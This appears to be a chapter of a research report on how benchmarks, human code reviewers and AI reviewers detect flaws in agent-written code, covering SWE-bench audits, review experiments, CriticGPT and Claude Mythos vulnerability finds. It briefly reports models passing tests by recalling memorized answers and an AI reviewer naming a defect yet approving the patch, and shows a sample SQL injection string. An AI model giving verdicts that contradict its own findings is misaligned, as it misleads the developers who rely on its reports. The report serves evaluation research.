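### Maintainers' standards applied to 2026 models

METR doesn't seem to have repeated its study with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in such comparisons. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

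The maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, and software applies them to each new patch without a maintainer reading it. Tests check the patch's behaviour, other checks limit which files it may change, and a language model answers questions about its quality. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score.

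In June 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared with the 34% in the table, because they are averages rather than shares of mergeable patches, and the tasks were chosen to be difficult. They are also out of date, since Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

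A blocker can be about code quality alone. In one task, the agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, these warnings will be split between two places. A maintainer can reasonably reject the patch for this, but tests would not catch the problem. Low scores on this benchmark therefore reflect both defects and objections to how the code is written, as do the rejections in the maintainer study.

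*SWE-Gate* (2026) tests functional requirements separately from requirements taken from maintainers' past review comments. Many of the agents' repairs passed the functional tests but violated the requirements from review. This approach works only for requirements that a test can check, but unlike a single verdict on whether to merge, it records which kind of requirement a patch failed.

### OpenAI's engineers audit SWE-bench Verified

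Experts can also re-examine the tests themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If one of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

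The 59.4% applies to only part of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, which is still higher than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

The audit selected tasks that a model often failed, which was a sensible way to find tests that reject correct code. Models tend to pass tests that accept wrong code, so tasks with such tests were unlikely to be selected. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about how many defects tests miss, which is the subject of the maintainer study.

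The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, because a patch that fails a faulty test can also be wrong. Some of the patches came from older models that fail many tasks with good tests, and METR didn't select the patches at random. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be several times higher.

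OpenAI found that a model may also pass a test because it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter with that name. Such code could be correct, but passing doesn't show that the model could have worked it out from the issue.

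The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon the benchmark, since memorized answers can make competitors' models look better than they are. But OpenAI published specific tasks and tests, so outsiders can check its examples.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, which it had chosen as a replacement less than five months earlier. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

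An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, based on the tasks, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

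This audit did look for tests that accept wrong code. The engineers chose "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete solution pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agents and researcher. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. It may be because an agent can investigate a failed test when a patch is wrongly rejected, but when a test is missing, someone has to notice without that clue that part of the request was never checked.

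Even 9.4% is probably too low. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which an overly lenient test won't produce. The figure also leaves out tasks where low coverage was a secondary problem. The automatically strengthened tests for this benchmark point to a higher figure too, although some of them may have been wrong.

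A model can still pass some broken tasks. If low-coverage tests were the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, the engineers found a different main problem in nearly 25%. A model that failed all of that second group could score at most about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original code, or happened to write a solution similar to the developer's.

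According to VentureBeat, Datacurve chose 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each of them three times. It estimated that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. Datacurve used a language model rather than a human expert to judge which patches were correct, so these rates include the model's mistakes. The company also offers a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. But random selection avoids the bias towards failed tasks in OpenAI's audits, and a human review designed in the same way would give a much better estimate of how often wrong code passes.

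## What share of the defects do human reviewers catch?

Human reviewers catch some types of flaw far more often than others. In two experiments with planted defects, developers with no instructions about security found a textbook vulnerability 65% of the time, an unchecked negative number 21% of the time, and a password leaking into a log 3% of the time. The researchers wrote all of this code themselves, and most of the reviewers were ordinary software developers.

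In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a greater willingness to report problems. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) cites the experiment for its conclusion that finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which could make manual review too expensive to be practical.

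### A textbook flaw and a negative number

Reviewers may know some attacks much better than others. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The researchers wrote the code for the experiment, so no participant already knew the project. They told participants only that they wanted to improve code review.

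For 80 participants, the change contained a SQL injection flaw. It pasted an employee's ID, exactly as received, between the quotation marks of a database query. Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID turns the query into this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='' OR '1'='1'
```

Because '1' always equals '1', the database returns every employee. Textbooks use this attack as a standard example.

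The other 66 participants got a version that used a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. A web shop has the same flaw if it accepts an order for minus eight pairs of headphones. The researchers also planted an ordinary edge-case bug in both versions to check that participants were making an effort.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type, and let those who had missed it look again.

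| Planted defect | Found at first | Found after the warning | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Edge-case bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | nobody | 76 of 146 (52%) |

The paper's text gives 18% for the first review of the negative number, but its own counts work out at 21%.

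Sixty people, 41% of the total, missed the vulnerability even after the warning, and 45 of them had the version with the negative number. Eight people said they had mistaken the edge-case bug for the vulnerability, so finding one defect can end a search too early. Otherwise, neither finding that bug nor years of professional experience predicted whether a person would find the vulnerability. People did better if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

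Some of the improvement after the warning may have come from reading the code twice. The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning.

### Asking for a security review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions before a single review. The 150 participants, again mostly developers, read a 160-line Java change that registered users of a web service. The researchers asked them to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests. Someone reviewing a coding agent's finished patch is in the same position.

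The change had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
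| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% with no instruction about security to 54% with a simple request to look for security problems. (The paper prints 61% in the last cell of the table, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The researchers report that instructed developers were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). In the uninstructed group, one person found the leaking password and seven found MD5. If these were eight different people, 8 found at least one flaw and 25 found none, which gives odds of 0.32. Since 92 participants found something in total, 84 of the 117 people in the other three groups did, which gives odds of 84 to 33, or 2.55. These odds are eight times as high, but the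 share of people who found something only tripled, from 24% to 72%. The 2021 paper similarly reports that reviewers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection than the negative number, but the shares, 65% and 21%, differ by a factor of three.

Reviewers given a checklist did not catch significantly more of the flaws than those given the plain instruction. The researchers tailored the shorter checklist to this change and included items that pointed to both flaws, yet more than half of the people who had it missed the password in the log. However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For MD5, the short checklist's seven-point advantage over the plain instruction has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

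Telling reviewers to look for security flaws can direct their attention without giving them the knowledge to recognize the flaws. Most of the instructed reviewers who explained why they had missed MD5 said they lacked knowledge or experience. The only uninstructed reviewer to notice the password in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff emails about this kind of leak. Three of the uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 said looking for such flaws wasn't their responsibility.

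Everyday review is probably closer to the uninstructed condition. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners what they look for in a review, nine mentioned security. After the survey mentioned it, 111 said they always consider it. Most worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, but about two thirds said their company provided no security training.

### What reviewers catch on real projects

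Volunteers in an online experiment have no stake in the code, and they may review it differently from a colleague's change that will go into a product. Records from real projects avoid this problem, but they include only the flaws that reviewers mentioned, not the ones that nobody noticed.

*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. That is about one request in 650, but it isn't a detection rate, since the number of vulnerable changes that passed unnoticed is unknown. How often reviewers discuss security doesn't give a detection rate either. *SeRe* (2026) reports that about 1% of review comments in Google's Chromium browser project discuss security, and *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis of 430,000 comments from open-source communities in which security defects made up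 less than 1% of the discussion. These low figures could mean that reviewers overlook security or that most changes have no security problem to discuss.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected reviews that caught security defects and reviews that missed them. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers review each other's changes before merging them. To find reviews that caught a defect, the researchers searched the comments on about 405,000 reviews for security-related words and checked the results by hand, which gave 516 reviews. To find reviews that missed one, they took security bugs that the project had later fixed and traced each back to the change that introduced it and the review that approved that change, which gave 374 reviews. The code dates from 2011 to 2019, so people wrote nearly all of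 it.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor synchronization of simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

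The counts of 516 and 890 come from separate searches, so their ratio (58%) is not the share of defects that reviewers caught. A longer list of search words or a stricter bug tracker would have changed that ratio.

The differences between defect types are more informative. Reviewers did well on flaws visible in a few lines of code, such as a call to C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, but badly on flaws that required running the code or understanding a large part of the program. Some of this contrast may come from the search method. The search words included "race" and "deadlock", which are common names for synchronization errors, but a review comment such as "should anyone be able to call this?" contains none of the search words. Synchronization errors are also hard to reproduce, so some that reviewers missed may never have reached the bug tracker.

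Even so, the pattern suggests that review adds most to testing by catching errors that depend on timing. Tests are poor at triggering these errors, which are among the flaws that the Chromium OS reviewers caught most often. Faulty access control is a worse problem, because tests, code scanners and reviewers all tend to miss it.

Reviewers on other projects may have different blind spots. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examined 135,560 review comments from the encryption library OpenSSL and the PHP interpreter. Reviewers raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. But errors in handling memory and other resources accounted for 17% to 29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities and only 4% to 9% of the discussion. In the Chromium OS sample, by contrast, reviewers caught 42 of the 58 memory-buffer errors.

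### Disagreement about flaws that reviewers have found

Experts can agree that a flaw exists but disagree about how serious it is or what to do about it. Two of the Chromium OS researchers independently judged 1,337 review comments and agreed almost perfectly on which ones had identified a real security defect. They had hindsight, since they could see the whole discussion and whether the code's author had made changes in response.

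In OpenSSL and PHP, developers tried to fix about 40% of the weaknesses that reviewers raised. They acknowledged another 30% to 36% without changing the code under review, sometimes promising a separate fix. According to Charoenwet and colleagues, disagreements about the right solution left 18% to 20% of concerns unfixed. In 6% to 9% of cases, the project merged the change with the discussion still unresolved. A reviewer can therefore detect a flaw, and raise the measured detection rate, without preventing its release.

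Severity often depends on facts outside the code. One instructed reviewer who noticed the leaking log in the 2022 experiment said it might not be a vulnerability if the people who could read the log could already read the database. Severity ratings can also change a study's conclusions, as they did in the OpenMRS comparison.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a patch is good enough to accept. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that had already been merged. When one expert rejects a patch and another accepts it, the second hasn't necessarily missed a defect, because both may have seen the same thing and judged it differently.

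### What a second or third reviewer adds

A few reviewers can still miss many defects if each catches only 30%. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of catching any given defect, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch about 66% of defects.

But the average is also 30% if each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each defect in one half and no chance of catching those in the other half. Three reviewers then miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of the first half and all of the second, so together they catch only about 47% of the defects.

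| Reviewers | Every defect has a 30% chance | Half have a 60% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

In the second case, even a thousand reviewers with the same knowledge would catch no more than half.

The experiments suggest that real defects fall between these extremes. At the 2021 rates, there is a 96% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen reviewers finds the SQL injection, but only a 51% chance that at least one finds the negative number. Three colleagues with the same training would probably do worse than three reviewers chosen at random, because they are more likely to miss the same defects.

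Better instructions can help more than extra reviewers. At the 2022 rates, four uninstructed reviewers would be as likely to find the use of MD5 as one instructed reviewer, and about 20 would be as likely to find the password in the log. The second estimate is very rough because only one uninstructed reviewer found the leak.

Field studies provide little evidence that having more reviewers means fewer missed flaws. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a review caught a security defect, after adjusting for other features of the review. *SeRe* describes a study of 3,126 open-source projects by Thompson and Wagner that found a strong link between thorough review and fewer vulnerabilities, but little effect from the number of reviewers. These are correlations, and projects may assign more people to riskier changes, which would hide some of the benefit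 of extra reviewers. Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know someone else is checking.

More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If three reviewers each report two false alarms, with no overlap, someone has to investigate all six.

### Why a review that finds nothing is weak evidence

When a reviewer reports no problems, the code may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something. The larger the share of defects that reviewers catch, the more reassuring that result is.

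In Endor Labs' tests of Claude Code with Fable 5.1, about 57% of the solutions that worked were insecure. If reviewers checked 1,000 such solutions and caught 12% of the flaws, as the uninstructed group did in the 2022 experiment, they would pass about 500 of the 570 insecure solutions and all 430 secure ones. This assumes that each insecure solution has a single flaw and that reviewers raise no false alarms. Of the solutions they passed, 54% would still be insecure, only three percentage points less than before the review.

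At the instructed group's detection rate of 54%, reviewers would pass about 264 insecure solutions, and the share of insecure code among those that passed would fall to 38%. That is an improvement, but few people would release a payment system with that chance of being insecure. The calculation uses detection rates for two flaws in human-written code, so its exact results shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

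A review is better evidence when the reviewer says what they looked for. "I signed in as another customer and couldn't open the invoice" rules out one specific flaw, whatever the reviewer's average detection rate. An approval with no explanation might come from someone who tested for that flaw or someone who read only the first file.

A reviewer may leave no comments because of a lack of effort. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft software engineers review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. About half of the engineers reviewed code every day in their normal work. Comments were optional at first, but some participants left none even on the code with bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

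### Would security specialists do better?

Very little of this evidence concerns security specialists. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience, to review the code without telling them what was wrong with it. Each engineer found both vulnerabilities. Their instructions mentioned security, so their results are best compared with those of the instructed developers, who found 54% of the flaws.

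Two people are far too few to estimate a rate. If only half of all security engineers could find both flaws, two chosen at random would still both succeed a quarter of the time. The code was also short and self-contained, and the researchers chose well-known types of vulnerability.

Years of programming don't seem to be a good substitute for security knowledge. They made no significant difference in the 2021 experiment, and in Chromium OS, people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. That may be because experienced reviewers got the more difficult changes or had too many to read. In the 2021 experiment, people who found the SQL injection were more likely to have taken security courses and to keep up with security news. Specialists would probably do better than the developers in these studies, but these results don't show whether they would find 60% of unfamiliar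 flaws or 95%.

### Do the results apply to generated code?

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether people judge code differently when a label says AI was involved. Butler and colleagues showed each engineer the same four pieces of code but varied whether they described the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they made. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves.

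Reviewers rated the same code as slightly less secure when the author's job title made them appear junior. A professional's general impression that code is secure is therefore rather weak evidence, unless they can say which attacks they considered.

The researchers don't report how many planted bugs the engineers found. Only one of the four pieces of code was generated by AI, and it had no planted bugs. So the experiment shows how these engineers respond to the label "used AI", but it doesn't show how well they find defects in generated code.

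*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes closer to measuring detection. In it, 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed code revision that could be correct or incorrect. Labeling the revision as written by a human or by an AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If coding agents produce larger and more complicated patches than people do, reviewers may miss more defects in them for that reason alone.

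Practitioners say they are more careful with generated code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving a pull request written by AI. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written pull request, and 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. These figures are self-reported, and the gap between the nine and the 111 in the survey by Braz and Bacchelli is a reason to be cautious about them.

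Warnings may work less well on someone who is already relying on a model's advice. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' reliance on the model. In the 2022 review experiment, by contrast, a short instruction nearly tripled the share of people who noticed MD5. The tasks differed, since Serafini's participants were developing software with an assistant rather than reviewing someone else's work, but many developers now do both at once when they check code they have just asked an agent to write.

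Paid contractors reviewed ChatGPT's code in the study by McAleese and colleagues, but they weren't security specialists. None of the other experiments described here gave the same reviewers comparable flaws in human-written and generated code, which would be the most direct way to test whether detection rates are similar for both.

The types of flaw give some reason to expect lower rates. Flaws that scanners can detect have become rarer in newer models' code, and many of these are visible in a line or two, like the ones the Chromium OS reviewers usually caught. Broken access control, the largest category in the audit by Deng and colleagues, is among the flaws those reviewers seem to have been worst at catching. Reviewers who find most planted SQL injections may still miss that an agent has let one customer read another's invoices.

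## Can AI reviewers take over the experts' work?

AI reviewers can do much of the search for flaws in a code review, and they have found some that people overlooked for decades. They also miss many flaws and report some that don't exist, so a person still has to check their findings and decide what the code should do. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code and describes the problems it finds. Some are given only a short piece of code, while others can search a whole codebase.

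An early example is CriticGPT, the reviewer that found both flaws in the /safedir function. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built it from a GPT-4 model in 2024.

### How contractors taught a model to review code

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then adjusts the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. McAleese and colleagues applied the method to critiques, which are lists of comments on a piece of code.

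A contractor who hasn't noticed a bug can't tell that a critique missed it. The contractors therefore added subtle mistakes to code that ChatGPT had written, then described each mistake as if they had caught it in a review.

Suppose ChatGPT had written this correct version of `last_items`:

```python
def last_items(xs, k):
    n = min(k, len(xs))
    return xs[len(xs) - n:]
```

A contractor could replace the body with `return xs[-k:]` and write, "When k is 0, this returns the whole list instead of an empty one." The contractor would then read three model-written critiques. One might point out the problem with k = 0, another might ask for a comment explaining the function, and a third might wrongly claim that the function changes the original list. The contractor would rank these along with the original description of the bug. Someone who knows about k = 0 will easily put the first critique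 above the other two, but someone who doesn't might prefer the confident false claim.

To keep the bugs subtle, contractors ran an existing AI critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. Critics trained only on rankings of unedited code did much worse, though GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

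A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm. To control this trade-off, the system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a number chosen by the researchers. Suppose one critique has two comments and r = 3.0, and another has four comments and r = 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the shorter one wins by 3.2 to 3.0. With λ = 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.8 to 3.6.

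### How CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the group of contractors that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years of Python experience and had about 50 minutes to review each piece of code.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although the paper gives the detection rates only in a chart. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' critiques in more than 80% of cases for planted bugs and in 63% of cases for bugs ChatGPT had made on its own.

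Neither set of bugs represents the mistakes in generated code well. People invented the planted bugs. The natural ones came from answers in which a contractor had already noticed a problem, so that set excludes bugs that contractors tend to miss.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' weaker results. The most important is that the contractors made fewer comments. The second is that they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and the third is that some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers consider these reviewers representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used in practice, but don't claim that they were the best available.

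The models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate quite high.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing mistakes.

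CriticGPT could also point out problems that people had missed. The researchers ran a version of it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference may arise because the answers rechecked with a critique were only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

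The code in these experiments was short, and the critic couldn't read other files. A flaw like the one in the invoice page can depend on access rules in other files, so the study is weak evidence about reviewing a coding agent's work on a large project.

### Newer models on known flaws

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tested three newer models on code from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared online. They ran four code scanners on 2,315 C, C++ and C# files, then reviewed a selection of the flagged files by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities.

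In September 2025, GPT-4.1 detected 46 of the 56, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and GPT-5 detected 44, roughly 80% each. A year earlier, GPT-4o had detected only 18 of the 32 in a smaller set, or 56%.

Only 31 of the 56 vulnerabilities were in code that ChatGPT had written, and the other 25 were in code that the developers had supplied. A scanner had already flagged all of them, so the 80% doesn't show how well the models find flaws that scanners miss.

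In the paper's results for individual flaws, all three models missed the same six of the 56 flaws. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared fewer than one on average (56 × 10/56 × 12/56 × 11/56 ≈ 0.4). Adding a second or third AI reviewer therefore helps less than the individual detection rates suggest, much like adding human reviewers with the same training. Two of the six were path traversal flaws, the same type as in the /safedir function.

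The models also raised false alarms. One file contained only a harmless line that printed a fixed message, but GPT-4.1 reported three security issues in it, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported four each. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it included the instruction that the models "must find security issues".

### Airbnb's own vulnerabilities

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used vulnerabilities that Airbnb had fixed in its own software. Outside researchers had reported some for a reward, security firms had found others in paid tests, and Airbnb's engineers had found the rest. Each flaw must exist in the code just before its fix and be gone just after, so the date of the fix shows when the flaw was present.

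In the first test, an AI agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced a flaw. A language model suggested which pull request that was, and a security engineer confirmed it by hand, which left 40 cases. In the second test, which had 49 cases, the agent searched the codebase as it was just before the flaw was fixed. The agents didn't know what the flaw was or whether there was one. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on an agent's findings would have largely fixed the flaw.

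| Model | Flaws found in pull requests | Flaws found in the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 49 (61.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 35 of 49 (71.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (36.7%) |

Airbnb had merged all 40 pull requests, so its checks at the time failed to stop these flaws. An extra reviewer that catches half of them would be very useful. But the results can't show that the agents are better than people, because the test leaves out every flaw that human reviewers caught before the merge.

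The codebase test was easier in some ways. The agents started from a list of modified files, apparently those that the fix later changed. The researchers also excluded cases in which a language model couldn't clearly recognize the flaw when given the description.

The evaluation doesn't measure false alarms. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri didn't count a finding that matched no known flaw as a mistake, because it could be a real vulnerability that nobody had reported. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, which exposed private messages, but reported missing access checks on five related pages or functions. Those reports might all be correct, but without knowing how many are, a company can't work out how much time its engineers would spend checking them.

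The agents' records show how some of the misses happened. Opus 4.7 didn't open a single file in 12 of the 40 pull requests, mostly because the changes were small and looked harmless. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 noticed the code that let people bypass an access check but described it only as unconventional. GPT-5.5 concluded from the same code that anyone could perform a restricted action without signing in. A security specialist who read Sonnet's comment might have recognized the flaw.

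All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- business-logic errors and resource exhaustion
- known vulnerabilities in outside libraries, which require looking up the library's version
- responses that include confidential fields, when nothing in the code marks them as confidential
- flaws where an outsider's data passes through several services before it does harm

Better tools could help with the second, and probably with the fourth. The third requires someone to tell the agent which information is confidential.

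The sample is small and comes from one company, and each result comes from a single run. Only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have raised its score.

### Naming a defect and approving the patch anyway

An AI reviewer can describe a defect correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At the high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it named the defect in its reviews of 16 of them. A team that used only the verdicts would merge all 28, including the 16 that a developer might have stopped after reading the comments.

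Rejecting every patch that received a criticism would catch those 16 but also block good patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that most false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shares. A maintainer would have to decide whether that behaviour is harmless or the official fix is also defective.

A second AI review might help, but small experiments can make the benefit look more certain than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI reviews on eight cases with planted defects, three times each. Two passes found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. Runs on the same code aren't independent, and after correcting for this, the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0625). Treating all 24 runs as independent would have made it look significant (p = 0.017).

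### Flaws that people had missed for decades

AI reviewers have also searched software that people had already tested and reviewed for years. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug, since fixed, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People must have written the older code because it predates code-generating models.

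Such finds show that a model can notice flaws that many people and automated tests have missed. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws the model overlooked in the same software.

Anthropic paid outside experts to check some of the results. The figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cover 281 open-source projects up to 22 May 2026:

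| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed in the original project | 97 |

The 90.8% is much higher than the 56% of distinct candidates confirmed in the audit by Deng and colleagues, but it may not apply to the other 21,119 reports. Anthropic (2026) says on its disclosure dashboard that it prioritizes the most serious findings for human review, so the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. The less serious reports could be wrong more often.

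Experts also mostly agreed with the model about severity. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes an earlier check of 198 reports, in which contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that these figures don't show how often the model flagged sound code. The later check provides part of that information: 174 of the 1,900 reports were invalid.

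The organizations that maintain the software provide some independent support. According to The Decoder, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. The internet company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and said the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. Both companies are partners in Anthropic's program. Mozilla's fixes are the stronger evidence, because Cloudflare's comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for either the model or the testers.

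By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Maintainers need time to deal with reports, so the ones without a known fix aren't necessarily wrong.

As with a human review, an AI review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. Livshits argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) that an AI reviewer can examine only a fraction of the ways a large program might behave, and may not have reached the flaw. An attacker with a better model or more time could search further. A team can at least repeat an AI review fairly cheaply when a better model comes out.

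### Does an AI review help the person who reads it?

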